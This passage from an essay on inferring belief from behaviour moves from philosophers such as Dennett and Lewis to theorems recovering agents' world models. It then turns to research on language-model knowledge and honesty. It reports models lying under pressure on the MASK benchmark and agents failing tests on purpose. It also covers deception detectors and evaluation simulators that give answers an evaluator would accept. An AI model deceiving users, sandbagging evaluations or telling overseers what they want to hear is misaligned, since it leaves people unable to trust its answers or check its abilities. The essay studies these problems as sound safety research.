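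The best evidence against the nephew may be what he had the chance to learn. If he works in a pharmacy, Lewis's principle of charity and Williamson's principle both imply that he probably knew what arsenic does. Dennett would agree, since he thought people normally learn the relevant facts about whatever is in front of them. Someone who watched a gun being loaded will find it hard to persuade anyone that he didn't know it was loaded. This inference is usually fair, but it would lead us to convict an innocent nephew who had worked in the pharmacy for years and been too inattentive to learn what arsenic does.

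A deceiver with no incriminating history is harder to detect. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne describes a man who looks at a cup in good light, says that there is a cup on the table, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He seems to believe the cup is there, but he might think that someone is tricking him with an illusion and be hiding that he has noticed. Byrne admits that this possibility is a little wild, and an ordinary onlooker can ignore it. It is more serious for someone who claims that the best interpretation of the man's behavior *makes* it true that he believes the cup is there, because that interpretation would be false if he were pretending.

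### When the best readings tie

Interpretivists hold that to believe something is to be interpretable as believing it on the best overall reading of one's conduct. On their view, if two readings tie for best, there is no further fact about which is right. Realists think there is a fact, and that the onlooker just doesn't know it.

Dennett thought such ties were possible but would hardly ever matter for human beings. He also thought there might be no fact about exactly what people believe when they deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. He denied that this made belief subjective. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone, without thinking of the stockbroker as wanting to buy shares. They would miss something real, because the stockbroker could have placed the order with countless other movements and the market would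 have reacted the same way.

Lewis was less willing to accept ties between interpretations. In 1974 he wrote that if two interpretations perfectly satisfied all the known principles, philosophers must not have found all the principles yet. He acknowledged that this was a statement of faith. But he allowed that several imperfect interpretations might be equally good compromises, for example of a compulsive thief's confused desires.

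Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, suggested two ways of describing someone when the best readings of their behavior tie. An interpreter can accept only what those readings agree on or, more daringly, everything that any of them includes. If Russell's two readings of avoidance tied, the first option would support only the conclusion that the man thinks arsenic would work against what he wants. The second would imply that he wants both to live and to die.

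Russell's example isn't a real tie, however, because what the man would do after a warning would favour one reading over the other. An interpretivist who takes such possible conduct into account can therefore agree with a realist that there is a fact about what he believes. They would disagree about the men who are 88% and 90% sure, if nothing either man could do or say would favour one reading. The interpretivist's view that there is no fact is attractive in that case, because it isn't obvious that a brain must contain anything that settles a difference of two percentage points.

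### Beliefs that never show

Byrne examines a version of interpretivism that he finds in Davidson and Dennett. On this view, a person believes something if and only if an ideal interpreter with the right information would be disposed to say that they do. The interpreter is a human being without the usual limitations, who never loses concentration or misapplies the rules, but who doesn't know in advance what anyone believes.

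His best objection is about a walker who, while thinking about philosophy, notices a rabbit in long grass, gives no sign of having seen it, and soon forgets it. The walker briefly believed that there was a rabbit ahead, but a film of the whole walk would show no trace of this belief. The interpreter could learn of it only by knowing what the walker *would* have done in other circumstances. For instance, the walker might have mentioned the rabbit if they had met a rabbit hunter a minute later.

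An obvious reply is to tell the interpreter what the walker would have done in every possible situation. Byrne answers that people never have this information when they interpret others. An argument for interpretivism that starts from how people interpret one another can't support a theory about an interpreter who works so differently.

Byrne also mentions someone with astonishing eyesight and hearing who believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is watching. As soon as an interpreter started watching, this person would notice and stop believing it. Interpretivists could say that the interpreter's opinion counts only for people who are being interpreted, but then they would have no account of what anybody else believes.

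These are good objections to defining belief by the opinion of an idealised onlooker. They don't show that belief involves more than actual and possible behaviour, and Byrne says he isn't arguing that it does. Someone could drop the interpreter and say the walker's belief depends directly on what he was disposed to do. This is closer to the view of Lewis, who used an all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise the problem and whom Byrne doesn't count as an interpretivist.

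### Beliefs as inner states

A realist can say that having a belief is like having a virus. An observer may have to guess from the symptoms, but the virus is either there or it isn't. In the arsenic case, one man's brain has changed because he read a warning, and the other's because he heard about a cure. This difference remains even if neither man ever touches the jar.

Elliott argues that the mature Lewis was a realist in this sense. Lewis identified beliefs and desires with inner states that cause behaviour, and identified those states by what they normally do in creatures of the same kind. He compared this to a faulty pocket calculator. If a certain circuit state means that a particular number is stored in memory, it means the same in a calculator where a defect stops that state from working normally. Similarly, a man who never seeks death may still want to die, if he is in the state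 that usually leads human beings to seek it.

This also answers the suggestion that everybody secretly wishes to die but is very bad at it. On Lewis's view, a state that led nearly everyone to avoid death couldn't be a wish to die. An onlooker doesn't need evidence against the suggestion, because it misuses the word "wish". But this doesn't settle whether a single unusual man wishes to live or to die.

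Papineau's *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993) defends a physicalist view of the mind and a "teleological" theory of mental representation. In such theories, what an inner state represents depends on its biological purpose, roughly what evolution or learning selected it to do. A realist can use this to explain how a belief can be about arsenic, and how it can be false, without mentioning an interpreter. A heart that can't pump blood still has the purpose of pumping it, and a belief can likewise fail to do what it is for.

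Interpretivists can reply that purposes may be as indeterminate as beliefs. A frog snaps at a fly because of an inner state that evolution may have selected for detecting flies, food or small dark moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, the same objects usually fit all three descriptions, so evolutionary history may not favour one of them. Realists can answer that human beliefs have many more connections with the world and with each other, which should exclude most alternatives.

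Dennett made almost the same point about thermostats. The state that switches on the boiler could control the water level in a tank if it were connected to different equipment, so nothing inside the thermostat makes that state about heat. If engineers gave the thermostat eyes, knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its states could be about fewer and fewer other things. He thought that only one interpretation would eventually be left in practice, though others would always be possible in principle. A realist who looked inside the brain of Russell's man would have the same problem, because a brain state doesn't show by itself what it is about. To recognise the belief that arsenic is a medicine, he would have to find out what causes that state and what it makes people do.

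## What an artificial agent's choices reveal about its model of the world

People routinely choose an artificial agent's goal, but they can't choose what Russell's man wants. Someone who types a destination into a delivery robot knows what the robot should be trying to do, and can enter a different destination to see how its behavior changes. If the robot is good at achieving whatever goal it is given, its choices carry information about how the world responds to its actions.

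Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this idea precise in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They proved that an observer who can set an agent's goals, and who knows that the agent pursues many of them competently, can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. They compare their procedure with two older ones: planning, which works out actions from a goal and a model of the world, and inverse reinforcement learning, which works out the goal from a model of the world and the agent's actions. Their own procedure works out the model from the goal and the actions, which in Russell's table means inferring the belief from the desire and the action.

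### Making the agent choose between two goals

The theorem covers environments with a limited number of states, such as positions on a grid. The agent can see which state it is in and has at least two possible actions. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. In this setting, a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities.

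A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The observer can find out the agent's policy for every goal.

The agent can be imperfect. For every goal up to some maximum depth, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible chance is 60% and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

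Suppose a robot can push a door that sticks. Each push opens it with a probability *p* that the observer doesn't know, and the door then swings shut. The observer gives the robot this goal:

*Either press the red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times, or press the green button, then push it ten times and have it open more than k times.*

The robot has to choose a button before it starts pushing. If *p* is 0.3, its chances are:

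| *k* | Chance of success after red | Chance of success after green | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Green |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Green |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Green |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

A perfect robot switches from green to red when *k* reaches 3, so the observer estimates *p* as 3/10. The robot switches at 3 only if *p* is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes instead of ten, it would switch at 30, which would put *p* between 0.296 and 0.306. The observer can infer this from the button presses alone, without seeing the door move. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible result gives a complete model.

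These choices work like Ramsey's bets, with success at the goal as the prize.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Richens and colleagues proved that for goals of depth *n*:

|estimate − *p*| ≤ √[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Each push adds two steps to the goal and the button adds one, so ten pushes have a depth of 21. For a perfect robot and a *p* of 0.3, the formula allows an error of up to 0.145. This is wider than the range in the example because the formula covers every case. Longer goals can make up for poor performance. With 100 pushes, the same limit holds for a robot whose chance of success is only a tenth of the best possible.

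In relative terms, the guarantee is weakest for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, a robot facing the ten-push goals could treat it as permanently stuck and lose almost nothing.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random movement, giving some agents longer records than others. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank at about the rate in the formula as agents became able to handle deeper goals. These results are encouraging, but the environment was very small.

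The theorem also assumes that the robot is right about the door. Suppose it wrongly takes *p* to be 0.6. It will switch at *k* = 6, and at *k* = 5 it will press green, which has a 5% chance of success, instead of red, which has a 95% chance. An observer who assumed this robot was competent would learn what it believes but would be wrong about the door. Richens and colleagues point out that even if an agent does well only by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model. Observers can therefore infer what an agent believes without assuming that it is right, but they need evidence that it is right to infer what it knows.

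That evidence is hard to get. The observer can count the robot's successes, but the best possible chance of success depends on *p*, which the observer is trying to find out. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for certifying that an agent has an accurate model of one transition, but the procedure takes the true probability as an input. It is useful for testing what an agent knows about a transition the observer already understands, but an observer who doesn't know *p* can't use it to learn about the door from the robot.

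### Agents that look one step ahead

Some agents pursue only goals they must achieve with their next action. To open a door immediately, such an agent needs to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. It would push if pushing worked 90% of the time and pulling 80%, and it would also push if pushing worked 2% of the time and pulling 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that even for a perfect agent of this kind, no procedure can use its policy to narrow down any of the individual probabilities.

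The buttons avoid this problem because the robot commits before the door moves, so the goal is more than one step long. Even a single push after the button would show whether *p* was above or below one half.

### Less demanding versions of the theorem

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that do, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The method needs this limit because a robot that chose its button by coin toss would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing about what it knows.

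Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work. The observer can ask the robot either to press green and have the door open on the next push, or to press red and have it stay shut for the next *s* pushes. If *p* is 0.3, pressing green has a 30% chance of success. Pressing red has a 34% chance when *s* is 3 and a 24% chance when *s* is 4, so a perfect robot presses red when *s* is 3 and green when *s* is 4. From this switch alone, the observer can infer that *p* is between 0.28 and 0.32, a narrower range than the ten-push goals gave.

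The theorem still holds for agents that can't see everything, even a blind robot. Because the robot has unlimited time, it can press the right button, then move at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It may never find out that it has succeeded. Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive and notes that it depends on defining the goals by what really happens. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying world at all.

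In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes that the agent has a low *average* loss rather than that it is competent at every goal. At *k* = 0, a robot that presses the wrong button loses 97% of its best chance of success, but at *k* = 3 it loses only 46%. A robot with a small average loss must therefore get nearly all the easy choices right, while mistakes on close ones add less to its loss. When part of the world is hidden, Nayebi uses tests about what the agent can observe and proves a weaker result than Cifuentes does. The agent's memory must distinguish between histories that call for clearly different bets, but the observer may be unable to recover the world behind them.

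Nayebi also shows that even a perfect model of the probabilities doesn't always determine what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Suppose pushing and pulling each open the door half the time. They might always succeed or fail together, or exactly one of them might work each time. The probabilities are the same either way, so the robot's choices can't show whether it thinks pulling would have worked when pushing failed.

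Lu and colleagues criticise the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. They prove that if an agent is imperfect and ignores its past, for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, at which it does worse than that rate allows. Small losses can add up, so an agent that keeps 99% of its best chance at each step will have less than 1% of it left after 500 steps. This is a good reason to certify a model one piece at a time, though it doesn't refute the original theorem, which sets a maximum depth and needs only a small set of goals. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) likewise prove that agents which follow instructions in ordinary language must have partial models, covering the actions that matter for those instructions.

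### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Often an observer can't keep changing an agent's goal and has only a record of what it did in one setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can predict from such a record about what the agent will do in a different setting.

The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and how well things turned out. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent has a causal model, which covers what would happen if something in the world changed, and that it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment.

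Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, here A and B. Each patient either recovers or doesn't, and blood pressure affects the result. The numbers they chose work out as follows:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Recover on A | Recover on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure at a certain level | 2/5 | 1/2 | All |
| Blood pressure at another level | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

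B looks like the safer prediction, since treatment B is better for some patients and no worse for the rest. Suppose the system then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at the level in the first row. For three-fifths of these people, the record doesn't show what either treatment would do at that level. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit the record perfectly. In one, 20% of the new patients would recover on A and 80% on B. In the other, 80% would recover on A and 40% on B. The system would choose B if it had the first model and A if it had the second, and the observer can't tell which it has.

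The observer can still set limits on B's advantage in the system's model. Among the two-fifths of patients whose blood pressure was already at that level, B's extra cures amount to 20% of all patients. Among the other three-fifths, the difference could be up to 60% of all patients in either direction. B's overall advantage must therefore lie between −40% and 80%. If nine-tenths of the patients had already been at that level, with the same recovery rates, B would gain 45% from them and could lose at most 10% from the others, so the observer could be certain that the system would choose B.

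The limits widen when the assumptions are weaker:

| What the observer assumes | Lowest possible advantage of B | Highest possible advantage of B |
|---|---|---|
| The system's predictions match the record and its goal is recovery | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| Its predictions may differ from the record by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| It pursues its own measure of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when a patient recovers | −0.64 | 0.82 |
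| Its goal may have nothing to do with recovery | −1 | 1 |

In the last case, the record gives no information about what the system will do. The same is true if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows how. Records from several environments can narrow the limits.

Even an observer who knows the system's goal cannot infer some of its beliefs. One example is whether the system believes a decision is unfair, meaning that the same patient would have done better or worse as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can never rule out that the system believes there is no difference, because no record shows the same person in both groups.

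### How much depends on knowing the goal

Someone who sees an agent pursue only one goal learns much less than the robot's observer, who can keep setting new goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) proved in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that if an observer starts with no idea how the environment works, a perfect policy for one goal provides exactly *n* log *m* bits of information about it, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, as much as the answers to 46 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. The policy identifies the best action in each state, but the environment's probabilities could still take infinitely many values.

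An observer who is wrong about an agent's goal may also be wrong about its model of the world. Suppose a robot correctly believes that *p* is 0.3 but cares twice as much about succeeding with green as with red. At *k* = 3, green is worth 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 and red is worth 0.65, so the robot presses green and doesn't switch to red until *k* = 4. A robot that cared equally about both and believed that *p* was 0.4 would press the same buttons. The two robots can't be told apart by questions with obvious answers either, because both press red at *k* = 10, where green can't succeed.

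An agent's competence limits how large this error can be. At *k* = 3 the biased robot settles for 54% of its best chance, and the formula allows an agent that imperfect an error of 0.20, which is enough to include the true value. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at known goals, so it is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any goal fits any policy.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system whose aims differ from people's could still behave as they want, or fail a safety test, when that serves its own aims. If the agent tries to succeed during the questioning, the observer can infer its model of the world whatever its motive, but will not learn what it intends to do with that model. If it fails on purpose, the observer may infer a model the agent does not hold.

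### Whether the agent uses the recovered model

The model an observer infers from an agent's choices may be only the observer's summary of them. Suppose an engineer who knows that *p* is 0.3 gives the robot a list of instructions to press green when *k* is 0, 1 or 2 and red when it is higher. The observer will recover 0.3, although nothing in the robot represents a probability or calculates with one.

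Richens and colleagues accept much of this. They say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. A lay summary of their paper, *General agents need world models*, includes the stronger claim that there is "no capability without understanding". The theorem supports that claim only if a list counts as understanding.

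They have a better reply to the objection that the model is entirely the observer's invention. Savage's method can assign beliefs and desires to an agent that acts at random, so those assignments are not evidence of what the agent has learned. Their own procedure recovers facts about the real environment, because the robot could not have pressed the right buttons so reliably without information about the door, which in the case of the list came from the engineer.

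A general agent faces far too many goals for anyone to list, so a list is unlikely in practice. But the theorem doesn't rule one out, because its proof uses only a small set of goals for each probability. A list could cover all of those and still be useless for any other goal.

An observer could distinguish the two kinds of robot by telling them that someone has oiled the door and it now opens twice as often. A robot that works from an estimate of *p* can update that one number, which raises its switching point from 3 to 6 for ten pushes and from 30 to 60 for a hundred. The robot with the list will keep its old switching points until someone rewrites every line.

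Researchers can run a similar test by altering a system's internal state that seems to represent some fact, then checking whether the system acts as if that fact had changed. This may reveal knowledge that an agent has but uses too badly to pass the competence test. Richens and colleagues warn that this internal test risks circular reasoning, because expecting the agent to adapt consistently is close to assuming that it has a causal model. But the test isn't circular if an agent can fail it, as the robot with the list would.

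## What a language model's answers show about what it knows

People who question a language model usually can't choose its goal, unlike the observer who questioned the robot about the sticking door. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it to predict text, then train it further to give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. Nobody knows exactly what goal the model has after this training, or whether it has one.

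Answering a question is still a form of behavior. If a language model answers that arsenic is a safe medicine, we can infer what it has stored about arsenic only if we know the answer's purpose. The false answer may be a sign of ignorance, as people ordinarily assume, or it may be evidence of knowledge, as Russell remarked of a deceiver's false answers.

### Four reasons for a false answer

Suppose a user asks a model whether arsenic is safe to take as a tonic, and it answers "yes".

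| Why it answered "yes" | Has it stored that arsenic is poisonous? | What might bring out the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No | Nothing, until somebody supplies the fact |
| Failure to retrieve the fact | Yes | A hint, a different wording or time to reason |
| Pleasing the user or playing a part | Usually | A neutral question, outside the part |
| Deceiving the user | Yes | Possibly nothing the user can ask |

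An ignorant model may have learned nothing about arsenic, or may have learned about it from Victorian advertisements. A model trying to please the user may agree because the user seems proud of the tonic, and one playing a part may be writing a quack doctor's lines. Unlike a deceiver, neither has to be trying to convince anyone that arsenic is safe. A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, so a poor result doesn't prove that it lacks an ability.

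These explanations can overlap. A model that has learned a fact only weakly may be more likely to contradict it when the user seems to want a different answer.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't produce

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested each fact in several ways to distinguish facts a model doesn't know from facts it knows but fails to recall. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis played its first gig, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

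The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question. They counted the fact as "encoded" if the model was right more than half the time on either task. They counted it as "known" only if the model passed all four ordinary questions, two in each direction, without seeing the passage.

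The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. But these models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when they answered without first reasoning in writing. Across the models, such reasoning let them recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

The scoring rules could produce much of this gap by themselves. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage, and its results were independent. It would pass at least one of the two storage tests 99% of the time, but all four ordinary questions only 66% of the time. Real results are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller. Calderon and colleagues also compared forward and reversed questions, which they scored the same way. Models did worse on the reversed questions, but they were no worse at picking the answers to them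 from a list. This is better evidence that the models had stored the connection but could not always recall it in reverse.

A hint can also bring out a stored fact, just as a first letter can help someone who has a name on the tip of their tongue. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 openly available models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. For answers longer than one token, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions. A random first token made the models less accurate.

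The hint gives away part of the answer. Someone who has never heard of arsenic won't name it when told the poison begins with "ars", but someone who has heard of several poisons may guess it. Sok and colleagues accept that a corrected error doesn't prove the model had stored the fact. But they found that models could also get most of these answers without the hint by reasoning in writing. Models also continued a correct first token more confidently than an incorrect one that had seemed equally likely and led to the same type of answer.

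The hint worked best when the model had nearly chosen the right token. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors where the right token was the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third of those where it ranked below the top thousand. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for many of the remaining errors.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers who can examine a model's internal workings can use these as well as its answers to study what it knows. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read some piece of information from these numbers. For example, they might train it on the activations for many right and wrong answers, and it learns how much weight to give each number to tell the two apart. They then test it on new questions.

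In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe to look for knowledge that models do not express. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right answer scored higher. In one example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

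| Answer | Correct? | Probability that the model gives it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's own probabilities rank the right answer higher in three of them, while the probe ranks it higher in all eight.

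Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions on three models, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. On average, the probe's measure of knowledge was 40% higher than the best measure that used only the model's outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. All three models were small because the method required too much computation to try on larger ones.

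The best output-only measure was to ask the model whether a proposed answer was true. Suggesting an answer and asking about it can therefore reveal some of what a model knows but fails to produce.

Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe that judges single statements might be detecting how uncertain the model is rather than whether it knows the fact. This is one reason they compared all the candidate answers to the same question.

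The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raise the more basic objection that a signal researchers can decode need not be a belief that the system uses. Botanists can infer past rainfall from a tree's rings, for example, though the tree makes no use of that information. The objection is strongest for the 9% of questions where the model never gave the right answer, since the information had no visible effect on its answers. It might still affect other behavior, such as how the model judges someone else's answer. Researchers can test this, as with the robot, by altering the model's internal state.

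### Answers under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, studied models that give one answer when nothing is at stake and another when they have a reason to say something false. In one scenario, the instructions tell the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure.

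The benchmark contains 1,500 scenarios with pressure prompts written by people. When a scenario was about a fact the model might have learned in training, Ren and colleagues also asked the model about it three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they added two related questions. If the answers were inconsistent, they recorded that the model had no belief. Otherwise, they compared its belief with its statement under pressure and counted a contradiction as a lie.

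Honesty is different from accuracy. A model that believes arsenic is safe and tells everyone so is honest but wrong. If a model with the same belief tells a user that arsenic is a poison because the user wants to hear it, its statement is true but counts as a lie.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the scenarios, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (correlation −0.60). A model's knowledge can therefore improve without its answers under pressure becoming more reliable.

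Lying normally requires intending to make someone believe the false statement. Ren and colleagues did not check for this intention, but chose scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone. As a partial check, they afterwards asked GPT-4o, using a question meant to take it out of its role, whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could recognise that its statements were false, but weaker evidence that it had meant to mislead anyone.

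Later models have often done better. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking based on 500 unpublished scenarios, gives scores from about 42% to 96%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for the coding model it describes and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's test results, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

The score in Scale Labs' ranking is the share of cases in which a model does not lie. Evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief therefore count toward the score, and these make up about 25–35% of responses. As a result, a model that answered the neutral questions at random could get a very high score.

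Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It follows instructions to say something it knows is false more often than they do, if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. This looks more like compliance than an attempt to mislead for its own purposes, though readers may be misled either way.

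Researchers can also reduce such falsehoods without teaching a model any facts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting the activations of Llama 3.3 70B raised its share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. This result partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann, because the adjustment changed what the model did. But the result shows that the model uses a signal connected with honesty in general, not that it uses a belief about any particular fact.

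### Lying, playing a part and changing one's mind

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a contradiction between two answers is not enough to show deception. A deception detector should identify when a model is deliberately trying to create a false belief. They argue that testing one requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that nobody has enough of them.

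A false answer may be little more than a reflex. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice. It might do this without representing what Alice will believe, much as an opossum plays dead without thinking about what the predator will conclude. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of how he expects the other players to react. To tell a reflex from a bluff, researchers have to change what the other party seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes too.

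The model may also be playing a part. When Smith and colleagues gave the secret service scenario to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it assured the President that the documents were safe, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a story. Ren and colleagues' method would count this as a lie. When asked separately, the larger and newer Google models mostly judged that such instructions were unlikely to come from real users, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The model may not have considered this until it was asked, but if it was playing a part, it was no more lying than an actor who says false things on stage.

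Finally, the instructions may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. When they gave Gemini roles from MASK and then told it to stop roleplaying, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again, but it was much harder to make it give up the claim that it was Qwen. They think the instruction had changed its belief about its own identity. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which counts against the alternative that it was just following instructions persistently.

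Smith and colleagues relate beliefs, desires and actions much as Russell's table does. We can usually assume that animals want to eat, mate and stay out of danger, and use this to infer what they believe from what they do. But researchers are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, so many different combinations of beliefs and goals could explain what it does.

They also adopt Dennett's test of predictive success, which is harder to apply to a model that only converses. A man who insists that arsenic is safe but refuses to drink it shows that he doesn't believe what he says. If a chatbot says that arsenic is safe in one conversation and poisonous in another, we have no more reason to count one statement as its real belief than the other.

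Smith and colleagues are right about single conversations, but researchers, unlike Russell's onlooker, can restart the same model repeatedly and change one detail each time. They can also read the reasoning that many models write before answering. Smith and colleagues accept that, in current models, reasoning that includes a plan to mislead the user is fairly clear evidence of deception. The absence of such a plan is weaker evidence of honesty, because written reasoning can leave out what produced the answer, and future models may be able to plan a deception without writing it down.

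Knowing a model's goal can make its deception easier to detect. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a detector that judges whether another model's answers are deceptive. On one set of examples, it would rate a randomly chosen deceptive answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one 92.6% of the time when it did not know what the model was trying to achieve, and 97.6% of the time when it did. Giving it the true facts as well added only 0.3 percentage points. Some of the deceptive answers were merely evasive, and the detector could not recognise them without knowing the goal. Smith and colleagues' objection still applies, since the accuracy of these percentages depends on whether the examples were labelled correctly.

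Even with good labels, a probe for deception can work only if different deceptions have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues imagine a system that looks up its replies in a table covering every possible question. Some of the replies might deceive people, but their positions in the table would not show which ones. Real language models are not built like this, but they might still produce different kinds of deception in different ways.

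### Honest answers and answers that evaluators would accept

Developers might try to avoid these difficulties by training models to be honest. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it believes about facts that the people asking can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that even perfect feedback on a model's answers can't guarantee success.

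They represent the world as a set of facts that cause one another. The model and the developers can each observe some of these facts, and the developers can reward answers only based on what they observe. In one example, a model receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and the developers want to know whether the sun was shining. Nobody measured the sunshine, so the developers can't check the answer directly.

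Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the model's own best guess. Let Pr be the model's credences, *Y* the fact in question and *o* what the model observes. The answer *y* is honest if, for every other possible answer *y*′:

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*)

A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report and rules a player offside is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for any agent that is capable enough and has enough information. This may seem to mean that developers only need to reward true answers.

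But somebody has to decide which answers are true. Suppose a human engineer trains a model to judge whether code is correct. The result might be an honest model, or it might be what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the engineer would judge to be right.

| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest model's answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
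| Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Subtle bug that the engineer misses | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

If the training examples include only the first two kinds of code, the engineer makes no mistakes and both models earn full marks, so feedback on their answers can't favour either model. Their answers differ only when somebody asks about code too difficult for the engineer, which is when an honest answer would be most useful.

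The main theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, and the training method does not favour one model over another when both perform equally well in training. The method may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict. If the training examples included subtle bugs, for instance, the honest model would lose marks for pointing them out. In that case, every model that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator.

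Scoring rules do not solve this problem. They give an agent that already wants the reward a reason to be honest, but developers need to shape what the model wants so that it stays honest when nobody is scoring it.

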